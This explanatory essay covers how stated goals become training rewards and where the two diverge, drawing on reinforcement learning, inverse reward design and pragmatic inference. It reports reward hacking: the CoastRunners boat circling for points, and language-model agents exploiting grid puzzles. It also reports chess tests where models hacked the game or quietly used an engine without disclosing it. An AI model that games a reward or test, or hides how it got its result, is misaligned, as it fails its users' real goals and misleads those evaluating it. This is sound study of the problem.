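# From instruction to reward: how a stated goal becomes a number to maximise, and where the two part

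## The chain from a spoken goal to a maximised number

People state goals in words, while many machine learning systems learn by raising a single number. Turning the words into that number requires *specification*, which CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines as conveying to a learning system precisely what its designers want from it. Some tasks are easy to specify, such as picking out the picture tiles that contain a traffic light. A task like running a business is harder to specify because, as Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, such real-world tasks have no built-in reward function, and the objective is available only indirectly, through the intentions of the person who wants the work done.

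Several steps lie between a person's words and what the machine does. The *instruction* is what the person says or writes. The *intended goal* is what the person wants to happen, including everything that seemed too obvious to mention. The *ground-truth evaluation* is the score by which people judge the finished system, such as a benchmark result. The *training reward* is the number that the learning algorithm receives while it learns. It can be the same as the evaluation but is often different, and choosing it well is a separate design problem. The *optimiser* is the algorithm that alters the system to increase the training reward, and *behaviour* is what the resulting system does. Theorists also speak of a *true reward*, a number that would score behaviour exactly according to the intended goal. For most practical tasks nobody can write that number down, so engineers use a measurable stand-in,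 called a *proxy*.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) imagine a household robot whose owner wants the house clean and everything back where it belongs, but whose reward goes up as visible clutter goes down. The robot can earn the full reward by putting things in the wrong cupboards or pushing them under tables.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on a numerical reward. Sutton and Barto (2018) give the standard textbook account in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, which describes a loop that runs in discrete steps. At each step the learner, called the *agent*, receives a representation of its situation, the *state*, and selects an *action*. One step later the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns a *reward* and a new state. The reward is always a single number, however complicated the state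 may be. A *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy in response to the rewards it receives.

A designer might want a robot arm to pick up objects and put them down somewhere else, moving smoothly as it does so. The states might be the latest joint angles and velocities, and the actions the voltages sent to the motors. Sutton and Barto suggest a reward of +1 for each object successfully placed, with a small deduction at every step for jerky motion, so that a single number reflects both goals.

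An agent that attended only to the next reward would do badly at anything that requires a sacrifice now for a gain later. The quantity to maximise is therefore the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on, while γ (gamma) is the *discount rate*, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a run lasts three steps. A policy that collects 2 points at every step has a return of 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 5.42. A policy that collects nothing for two steps and then 6 points has a return of 0.81 × 6 = 4.86. Both end with six points, but the learning algorithm will favour the first. If runs have no fixed end, a steady trickle can be worth a good deal: one point per step for ever has a return of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, which beats an immediate prize of 9 points that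 ends the run. (In practice outcomes are uncertain, and the algorithm works on the average return that a policy can expect.)

Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program should earn its reward only for winning. If it also earned points for capturing pieces, it might find a way to capture them even if that meant losing the game.

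Following this advice does not guarantee a good reward. In one of the chapter's exercises, a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and zero otherwise, with no discounting. After a good deal of training it is no better at escaping, and Sutton and Barto ask why. The problem is probably that an escape after ten steps and an escape after ten thousand both return exactly 1, so the robot gains nothing by hurrying. The designer wanted it to get out quickly but rewarded it only for getting out. A reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze fixes this, because the quick escape then returns −10 and the slow one −10,000.

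### The boat race

The best-known case of a reward diverging from its goal comes from a video game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). The company was training agents on a collection of games, including CoastRunners, a boat race. Most players take the goal to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

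The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored higher than any boat could by completing the course normally, and on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

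| Link | In the boat race |
|---|---|
| Instruction | None reached the agent; to a person one would say "win the race" |
| Intended goal | Finish quickly, if possible ahead of the others |
| Ground-truth evaluation | The game score, used as a benchmark result |
| Training reward | The game score again |
| Optimiser | A reinforcement learning algorithm |
| Behaviour | Endless circles through three targets in a lagoon |

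The chain breaks between the second row and the third. Every later step worked, and the optimiser raised the score it was given past the human level. Researchers call it *reward hacking* or *specification gaming* when a system gets a high training reward in a way that fails the intended goal. The same number appears in two rows because the benchmark also used the score, so the benchmark result alone would have looked like a success. Someone would have had to watch the boat, or check whether it ever finished, to notice the failure.

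OpenAI concluded that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants an agent to do, so engineers use proxies that are imperfect but easy to measure. This often works well, and theorists have since tried to prove when it must fail. Clark and Amodei thought that an agent that imitated human players would have avoided the lagoon, since the vast majority of people try to finish the race, and that a very small amount of human feedback might also have prevented the problem. They were more cautious about inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games, because an agent that had learned from racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road matters little when the stakes are higher.

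Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had already raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He considered machines that would learn to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, since nobody could train them on real wars. If the game's rules for victory did not match what a country actually wanted, he expected the machine to produce a policy that won on points at the cost of every real interest, including national survival. He compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. He wrote that if people cannot step in once the machine has started, they need to first be sure that the goal they have given it is the one they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

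Wiener also rejected the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in. The draughts programs of his day could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of playing and training. A more famous example is DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which played the Go champion Lee Sedol in the same year as the boat race. In the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line, although Go players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth. Dharna and colleagues recount, from an interview with DeepMind's David Silver, that players were so shocked they suspected the operator had made a mistake. The move helped to win the game. Odd behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that the reward is wrong, and a designer who suppressed everything unexpected would lose the good surprises with the bad. Go and CoastRunners differ earlier in the chain, where the goal becomes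 a reward. In Go the reward records winning, which is what people want from the player, while in CoastRunners it recorded something other than what people wanted.

Failures like the boat race still happen ten years later. Dharna and colleagues collect 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, 16 of them newly documented and told by the scientists involved. They argue that large models trained on internet text have not removed this kind of failure and can make it worse. The collection shows that the failure persists across methods, but it can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because people tend to remember and pass on the striking cases.

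Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They gave language models text versions of small grid puzzles that researchers had devised in 2017 for reinforcement learning agents. The relevant puzzles each have a reward that the agent observes and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. One puzzle is a miniature boat race, in which the agent should follow arrow tiles round a circuit. In a run that Çağatan and Zhao reproduce, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping onto one arrow tile and back off it, and continued after noting the oscillation in its written reasoning. GPT-5-mini's hidden score averaged 12.66. The Chinese model Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove proper laps and averaged 48.42.

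GPT-5-mini's looping is less like CoastRunners than it appears. The boat that circled the lagoon outscored every boat that raced, but GPT-5-mini's looping earned less observed reward than Qwen's laps, 9.43 against 24.07, so it did worse on the reward as well as the goal. Another of the puzzles is closer to the 2016 case. It offers a shortcut through a hazardous region, and all four models that Çağatan and Zhao tested took it whether or not a supervisor was present. On that puzzle, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 in observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden score.

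The models in these tests saw the grid and the available actions but no statement of the goal, so one could object that they simply had not been told what it was. Çağatan and Zhao checked this by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. The instruction helped a good deal but was not enough. The model's hidden score in the boat race rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half the score of the Thinking version, which had received no instruction.

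### Two places where the chain can break

In CoastRunners the reward did not express what people meant. Even when the reward is right, a second kind of failure is possible, because the trained system may come to pursue something else. The usual names for the two problems come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). *Outer alignment* means closing the gap between the programmers' intended goal and the training objective, and *inner alignment* means closing the gap between the training objective and the objective that the trained system itself uses. The paper's inner problem concerns a system that has learned to search among possible actions or plans for those that score well by some internal standard. That standard comes from training, not from the programmers, and it only has to do well enough on the training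 tasks.

Their toy example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in training every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward in every training maze. In new mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may reliably head for either the doors or the red objects. If it heads for the red objects, the cause is that the training mazes never separated the two goals, not that someone wrote a bad reward.

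*Outer vs inner misalignment*, a 2022 essay by the researcher Richard Ngo, offers a rough test for telling outer and inner failures apart when a trained system acts competently in a new setting but does something undesirable. The failure is outer if the original reward function would give that behaviour a high score, and inner if it would give it a low one. By this test, the lagoon boat is an outer failure because its behaviour scores high, and the maze agent is an inner failure because standing beside a red object scores zero.

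The first failure, a reward that does not match what was meant, is the main subject from here on. Whether trained systems pursue their reward at all is a separate question with its own evidence. But the line between the two is disputed, and Ngo's own essay shows why. The test requires applying the original reward function to situations it was not designed for. This is easy for doors in a maze, but when the new setting is very different from the old one, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward, even if it was originally a human judgement, and the label depends on which extension one picks. Ngo then suggests asking whether the training rewards or the way the system generalised from them mainly caused the misbehaviour, but he grants that both contribute to every action.

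Others doubt that the distinction describes systems at all. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has said that in general one cannot identify an outer part and an inner part of a system. He mostly uses the terms for a plan to first develop an objective that captures what people want, then build a system that has internalised it. Alex Turner quotes him in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, a 2022 essay that argues against that plan. Turner regards reward as a tool that shapes a network during training, as a chisel shapes a statue, and a chisel does not have to look like the statue. On this view, a reward can differ from the goal and still work, provided that training on it yields a system that behaves as people want.

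Turner is right that a mismatch between reward and goal is not yet a failure, and Sutton and Barto's robot arm may turn out well even if its reward omits most of what its owner cares about. But this doesn't much help a designer, who has to choose the reward before seeing the result. OpenAI's researchers used a score that looked sensible for a racing game, and training on it produced a boat that went round in circles.

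## What an instruction leaves unsaid, and how the rest can be inferred

Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, agents built on language models receive an instruction, but it usually covers much less than the goal behind it. Someone who tells an assistant to "Delete old documents to free up space" doesn't add that it should keep current projects and files that have no backup, because another person would know. This example comes from *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), which tested 16 models on 205 everyday requests. Each request came with requirements that a person would expect but not state, and the model could discover them by exploring simulated apps and devices before acting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3 per cent of cases. Models would probably do better on a representative sample of requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept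 only cases on which at least one leading model had done badly. They also required at least one leading model to pass each case, which showed that the hidden requirements could be found.

Agents fail in different ways depending on which part of the goal is missing. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks with complete specifications, such as setting the permissions on a directory, and blurred or removed the goal, the background information or the restrictions on how to do the work. They ran five models in four *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to its tools. When the goal was unclear, the agents completed 57.2 percentage points fewer tasks than with the full specification. When the restrictions were unclear, they completed only 2.1 points fewer, but the share of runs that stayed within the restrictions fell by 73.0 points, so checking only the finished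 work would have revealed little of this problem.

Some of that fall is unfair to the agents, because Huang and colleagues marked every run against the full list of restrictions, including any they had deleted from the task, and no reader can be sure of guessing a rule that nobody has mentioned. The researchers also estimated what would have happened if every agent that asked for clarification had received the complete specification. The agents would have finished a good deal of the work they had left undone, but they would still have broken most of the same restrictions, presumably because an agent that doesn't suspect a rule exists has no reason to ask about it.

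*FDE-Gym* (2026), a benchmark in which models build systems for a sponsor and can question the people involved, reports a similar result. Three leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.82 when the constraints were stated, and between 0.39 and 0.62 when they had to find the constraints themselves. Making the request vague, and then misdirected, lowered scores by only another 0.04 on average, which may not be a real difference. Part of the first drop came from a penalty for each question, since the models went from asking at most 7 questions per task to at least 11.

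### Literal and pragmatic reading

A *literal* reader takes words at their conventional meaning, while a *pragmatic* reader also asks why the speaker chose those words over others. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) give a standard example in *How to talk so AI will learn*. Alice says she ate some of the cookies. This would be true even if she had eaten every one, but Bob concludes that she left a few, because otherwise she would have used the more exact word, "all".

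Bob's conclusion depends on his model of how Alice picks her words, and he will reach the wrong conclusion if that model is wrong. The usual theory assumes that the speaker wants to be informative. Someone who gives a machine a task has a slightly different goal, because they want the machine to do well. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), by the same group, models a speaker with this goal, who chooses words to raise the reward the listener will later collect.

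### The mushroom guide

On a foraging trip, a guide knows what each mushroom is worth and a tourist does not. The guide sees the first patch and says one thing to the tourist. The tourist then picks one mushroom from that patch and one from each later patch, which the guide will not see. The *horizon*, H, is the total number of patches. With H = 1, the guide supervises the tourist's only choice, and with a large H, the tourist makes most choices unsupervised.

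The guide can give either an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description of what one feature is worth, such as "green is worth +2". A literal tourist follows an instruction if that mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random. If given a description, the tourist believes it, assumes nothing about the other features, and usually picks whichever mushroom now looks best.

Sumers and colleagues score an utterance u by two quantities. Its *present utility* is the reward the tourist can expect in the visible patch s:

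U_present(u) = Σ π(a | u, s) · R(a)

Here R(a) is the value of mushroom a, π(a | u, s) is the probability that the tourist picks it after hearing u, and the sum runs over the mushrooms in the patch. The *future utility* is the same quantity averaged over all the patches that might come up later. A guide with horizon H adds them together:

U(u) = U_present(u) + (H − 1) · U_future(u)

The guide does not always find the best thing to say, so the model gives each utterance a probability that rises steeply with its utility:

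S(u) ∝ exp(β · U(u))

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and β sets how reliably the guide picks higher-utility utterances. In the simulations β is 10, so an utterance with 0.1 more utility than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

Suppose that green is worth +2, blue −2, spots +1 and stripes −1, while red and a solid texture are worth nothing. Three colours and three textures make nine kinds of mushroom, and any three different kinds can form a patch, so there are 84 possible patches. The patch in view holds a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). Four things the guide might say come out as follows, with rounded figures:

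| Utterance | Present | Future | Total, H = 1 | Total, H = 2 | Total, H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| "Spots are worth +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 2.46 |
| "Spots are worth +2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.63 | 2.90 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.61 | 3.16 |

The direct instruction earns one point in the current patch. In a later patch, the spotted red mushroom turns up one time in three and earns another point. The rest of the time, the tourist picks at random among the other kinds and loses an eighth of a point on average, so the future utility is 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/8 = 0.25. The remark about green doesn't help in the current patch, which has no green mushroom, so the tourist picks at random and loses 0.67 points on average. But 64 of the 84 patches contain a green mushroom, and once the tourist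 has three more patches to visit, the remark about green is the best of the four.

Sumers and colleagues ran the simulation from all 84 starting patches with horizons from 1 to 10. Guides with short horizons talked about the patch in front of them, and what they said was of little use elsewhere. With a horizon above 2, guides who could use either form used only descriptions. People watching a machine do one job will therefore tend to say things that are true of that job. A machine that stores their words as a standing rule will apply them to cases the speakers never considered.

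The table also shows a false statement scoring higher than a true one. This guide's utility does not reward honesty, and exaggerating the value of spots makes the tourist more likely to choose the right mushroom.

### Working back from the words

A pragmatic tourist runs the guide's reasoning in reverse. Let w stand for a full set of feature values. The tourist begins with some belief P(w) about them and, after hearing u in patch s, revises it:

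L(w | u, s, H) ∝ S(u | w, s, H) · P(w)

A pragmatic tourist gives more weight to feature values that would have made the guide more likely to say u. Suppose the guide says "take the spotted red one" in the patch above, and the tourist thinks it equally likely that only spots matter or that only redness does. If spots mattered, the guide would almost certainly name that mushroom. If redness mattered, the striped red mushroom would be equally good, and the guide would name each half the time. The odds are therefore two to one for spots. In a patch without a spotted red mushroom, the pragmatic tourist now has a reason to prefer spots, while a literal tourist has learned nothing about what to choose there.

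This works best when the tourist knows the guide's horizon. When Sumers and colleagues paired a guide who was thinking only of the present patch with tourists who assumed a longer horizon, the tourists read too much into the words and did worse than the literal listener. The table shows why. Colours matter more than spots, but a guide looking at that patch might well say that spots are worth +2. A tourist who takes this for general advice will conclude that the colours can't matter much, because a guide giving general advice would mention what matters most.

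The remedy is for the tourist to treat the horizon as one more unknown and to add up the possibilities:

L(w | u, s) ∝ Σ S(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w), summed over H

The tourist then takes a direct instruction as a sign that the guide was thinking of the moment, and a description as a sign that the guide was thinking further ahead. The tourist draws weaker conclusions this way but risks less on a single guess.

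The results so far came from simulations. For the longer paper, the group recruited people to play the guide, kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks, and collected 2,772 utterances from them. As the model predicted, people mostly gave direct instructions when a tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit more. Sumers and colleagues then measured how well different listeners would do in future patches using those utterances. A perfect chooser would average 1.75. The literal listener averaged 0.79, a listener that assumed H = 1 averaged 0.83, one that assumed H = 4 averaged 0.91, and one that inferred the horizon averaged 0.94. Inferring the horizon helped, but assuming too long a horizon looks less harmful here than in the simulations. These guides had a mixture of horizons, and a listener that always assumed a long one was often right.

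People also departed from the model by regularly telling the truth when exaggerating would have served the tourist better, for example by saying that spots were worth +1 instead of +2. The pragmatic listener allows for exaggeration, so it partly discounted these true statements. It did better than the literal listener by 0.42 on direct instructions but worse by 0.07 on descriptions, so pragmatic inference can hurt when people say exactly what they mean.

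### "The JetBlue flight"

The mushroom guides picked their utterances from menus, but Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) studied free text in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. They use the example of a customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". Suppose that flight is the most expensive on offer. A system that looked only at the choice of flight might conclude that the customer likes expensive flights. But the customer could have asked for the expensive flight and didn't, so they probably chose it for the airline. They may still prefer to pay less when other things are equal.

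In the speaker model that Lin and colleagues built, words serve to get the right flight booked now and also to tell the listener about the speaker's preferences θ:

S(u | θ) = α · P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ)

P_action is the probability of saying u to point out the best flight in the current list. P_reward is the probability of saying u to describe the preferences themselves, whatever the list contains. The parameter α, called the speaker's nearsightedness, is set to 0.5 and plays much the same role as the mushroom guide's short horizon.

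The data came from pairs of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. One worker in each pair received random preferences over eight features, such as carrier and price, and the other had to book flights for that person. The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances. Some described one option ("i like the flight that is $64"), some set out the speaker's tastes at length, and many did some of both. The inferred preferences were tested on new sets of three flights, where a random guess would pick the right one a third of the time. Reasoning from the flights alone was right 52.8 per cent of the time, from the words alone 57.8 per cent, and from both together 59.1 per cent.

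Most of the benefit came from taking the words as evidence about preferences. Adding the flights helped little on average, although it helped more as a game went on. A score of 59.1 per cent is about what a system would get if it knew three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the rest. Even that score may overstate how well the method works, since Lin and colleagues evaluated it on the 91 games in which the human pairs had understood each other best. A system still can't tell from "i like the cheap jetblue flight" whether the speaker likes JetBlue or is just picking out a flight.

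### The written reward as evidence

An engineer who writes a reward function is in much the same position as the mushroom guide, writing something that works in the situations they have in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) made this point five years earlier in *Inverse Reward Design*, and argued that a robot should treat the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it.

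"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths where it can and avoiding grass. She tests it on maps with dirt, grass and targets, and it behaves well. Then the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight in.

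The alternative is to ask which true rewards would have led Alice to write what she wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by the designer's own lights, in the world the designer has in mind. Turned round with Bayes's rule, this gives a probability for each candidate true reward:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

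The written reward is w̃, a list of weights on features such as "steps on grass", and w is a candidate for the weights Alice really has in mind. M is the world she tested in. The robot works out how it would behave in M if it followed w̃, and φ̃ lists how much of each feature that behaviour would involve on average. The product w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour to someone who wanted w. As before, β stands for how good the designer is at the job. The divisor Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written, so a candidate doesn't score higher merely because it assigns a high value to all behaviour.

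The test maps contained no lava, so the entry for lava in φ̃ is zero, whatever reward Alice might have written. Any weight on lava is multiplied by zero, both in the exponential and in Z(w), and so has no effect on the result. The robot therefore doesn't treat Alice's reward as evidence about lava, and its belief about lava stays the same. It does learn a good deal about grass, because Alice's reward kept it off the grass.

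The robot still has to decide where to go. Averaging over the candidates doesn't help. Suppose it considers three possible values for a lava square, +10, 0 and −10. The short route costs 6 points in steps and crosses two lava squares, while the detour costs 10. On average lava is worth nothing, so the short route scores −6 and wins. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the route whose worst case is best:

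chosen route = argmax over routes of ( min over candidates w of w·φ(route) )

At its worst the short route now scores −6 − 20 = −26 and the detour still scores −10, so the robot goes round.

The same method can prevent some reward hacking. In another version of the test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed on the training maps, and the written reward relied on one of them. On the new maps, one sensor identified some squares as the target while the other identified them as grass. A literal robot went to those squares if they were nearer. The cautious robot took into account that a reward based on the other sensor would have fitted Alice's tests equally well, so it went to a target on which both sensors agreed. The paper compares the two sensors to points and winning in the boat race.

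In these simple maps, the robot reliably avoided the lava. It also did well when it had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 measurements, as long as the reward applied directly to those measurements. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target before the robot began reasoning about the reward.

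### What the inference takes for granted

The robot needs information about which situations Alice had in mind. In the experiments, the researchers supply this by giving the robot the training map. A person speaking to a machine provides no such map, so Sumers and colleagues had to make their listener infer the horizon. The method also assumes that Alice's reward works well in the situations she considered, and that her mistakes there are random rather than consistently biased. Finally, the robot must be able to represent her true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used weighted sums of features, and they give the example of terrain coded by its red, green and blue values, where probably no weighted sum comes close to what Alice wants.

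Z(w) is hard to compute exactly because the robot would have to plan its behaviour under every reward that Alice might have written. It can be approximated with random samples, or by treating the written reward as if Alice had demonstrated the behaviour it produces, but both methods still require solving a planning problem inside the calculation. That is feasible for a small grid but not for much larger problems.

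Excessive caution is the hardest problem to get rid of. A robot that plans for the worst avoids anything its designer never thought of, even something good. *Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of "a giant pot of gold" and suggests that the solution lies in asking the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea with the example of Alice, who is training an agent to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. The agent never wrongly picks an overnight flight in her tests, so she forgets to penalise them. Inverse reward design correctly remains uncertain about whether she minds flying overnight, but has no way to find out. The new method asks her to choose between two candidate rewards, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She prefers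 the second, and the agent learns that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

In simulations small random questions of this kind overtook ordinary inverse reward design after about five answers, and well-chosen questions did better again. But Mindermann and colleagues generated the answers with the same formula that their method uses to interpret them, so the tests can't show how it copes with people who answer in some other way. (Methods that repair a reward from feedback on the trained system's behaviour start from the same worry.)

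### "Your ability" at chess

Current language models draw on vast amounts of human conversation and do a good deal of pragmatic inference without a formula. To test how far this goes, researchers have repeatedly told models to beat a chess program and watched how they try to win. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research ran an early version in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 often hacked the test unprompted, while the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play would not work.

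On 12 November 2026 Minh Hoang published *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, a replication of a more recent chess test by Dean Valentine. The prompt told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" and that the aim was to measure its ability to beat the best chess algorithms. Only a win would score. Astra had access to a chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves, and the prompt did not forbid using it. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs. It won 19, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answers.

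Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file that defined them as what the model could do through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not mention engines or tools. In five runs with this prompt, Astra read the definition first, never used the engine and lost every game. Hoang then tried 41 wordings three times each and gave the five most promising ones ten new runs each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning", without a definition, reduced engine use to one game in ten.

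Five runs are too few to establish the exact rate. If Astra still used the engine 40 per cent of the time under the new prompt, five clean runs in a row would occur about once in 13 attempts. Chance can't explain the fall from 20 out of 20, and the later runs also support that fall, but the result concerns one model on one task.

Hoang takes it as evidence that the original words were ambiguous. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, and a model trained that way might reasonably count the tools around it as part of its ability. The rest of the prompt arguably encourages this. Astra lost all five games it played under the definition, so a reader trying to work out the test's purpose may decide that "beat the best algorithms" makes sense only with help. Astra's response to the definition also supports this reading. It stopped using the engine once it had the definition, even though a loss scored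 zero, whereas a system that only maximised its score would have kept using it.

The case for calling it cheating is that a person would hardly have misunderstood the instruction. Everyone knows how strong chess engines are, and we learn nothing about the model by watching one engine play another. Hoang concedes that a test of chess ability reasonably implies choosing one's own moves. It also looks bad that Astra didn't mention the engine, though the prompt didn't ask it to explain its methods. Besides clarifying the instruction, the new wording may draw attention to the rule and make it harder to ignore, so a model that had understood the test all along and disregarded it might respond in the same way as one that had misunderstood.

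The experiment therefore can't distinguish between the two readings. It could help to show Astra the original prompt in a separate conversation and ask whether the prompt permits an engine. If Astra usually answered no, ambiguity would be a poor explanation for the 20 games.

In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long objected that finding the right words afterwards is not much use. Hoang could try dozens of phrasings and see which one worked, but someone who gives an agent a real task has to know in advance that it will do what they mean. The objection holds whether Astra misunderstood the prompt or ignored it, because either way the original test would have recorded 19 wins as a measure of Astra's chess when the engine had found the moves.

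## Whether a single number can express the goal

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that a fully specified goal can be turned into a reward. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, stated this assumption in 2004 as the *reward hypothesis*, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. If the hypothesis is true, every goal has a reward that fits it, though that reward may be hard to find. Otherwise, there are some goals that even a perfect designer could not express as a reward.

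Whether a single number can express the goal depends on what information the reward may use. The usual kind is a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the state that follows). A reward that used the whole history could express more, but an agent almost never encounters the same long history twice, so it would have little to learn from.

### Three ways to state a task

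Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagined a designer who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learner only through a Markov reward. Naming the best behaviour is not always enough to describe the task. On a grid with a goal square and a fire, an agent that stands still and an agent that walks into the fire both miss the goal, but the designer minds the fire much more. The paper therefore allows three ways to state a task:

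- a set of acceptable policies, which must all earn more than every other policy;
- an ordering of policies, which can separate great from good and good from bad, and can leave some policies unranked;
- an ordering of trajectories, meaning particular runs of states and actions, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get to the halfway point within twenty".

For each of the three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward ranks all four above every other policy. A DeepMind post about the same work (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of going all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether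 a clockwise step is right depends on which way the agent was already going, which can't be determined from its position.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) restate the result as if every finite environment had a task that no Markov reward function can express, a stronger claim than the 2021 paper proved. In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable policies.

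### The same language at both doors

A smaller example shows why these tasks fail. A reception robot greets visitors at an east door and a west door, in English or French. Each visitor is equally likely to come to either door, whatever the robot does. The owner says, "Use the same language at both doors. I don't mind which." The robot's state records only which door the visitor is at.

With a discount rate of 0.9, all the greetings in an endless run have a total weight of 10, which is 5 for each door on average. These weights are the robot's *visit counts*, which measure how often a policy takes each action in each situation, with later visits counting for less. The return is the sum of each visit count times its reward. Let a and b be the rewards for English and French at the east door, and c and d the rewards for English and French at the west door.

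| East door | West door | Return |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 5a + 5c |
| French | French | 5b + 5d |
| English | French | 5a + 5d |
| French | English | 5b + 5c |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to 5(a + b + c + d), and so do the returns of the two mixed ones. If both acceptable policies earned more than both mixed ones, the first total would have to be larger than the second. No choice of a, b, c and d can achieve that. A reward of 1 for every English greeting, for example, gives 10 to English at both doors and 5 to each mixture, but 0 to French at both doors, which the owner would have liked just as much. (Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this task, in which the agent must act differently in two states, and the same argument applies.)

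An owner who wants a robot to speak the same language at every door, whether English or French, could pick English and reward that. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. They don't think this is enough, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. The English reward ranks a robot that speaks French everywhere below one that switches language between doors, although the owner would prefer the consistent robot.

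The problem is solved if the state also records the language of the last greeting, and the robot gets 1 whenever it uses that language again. A robot that sticks to one language earns 1 for every greeting after the first, a return of 9. A robot that uses a different language at each door earns 1 only when two visitors in a row use the same door, which happens half the time, so its return averages 4.5. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) repaired the two-state task by adding to the state in this way in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*. In the robot example, the addition raises the number of states from two to six, because each door can be combined with a last greeting in English, a last greeting in French or no earlier greeting.

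### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm for each of the three kinds of task. The algorithm for a set of acceptable policies computes the visit counts of those policies and of every policy that differs from one of them by a single action. It then looks for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and the other policies a lower one. These requirements are linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards, so the standard method of linear programming either finds a solution or shows that none exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using the algorithms to detect when the state leaves out something the task needs, as it does for the reception robot.

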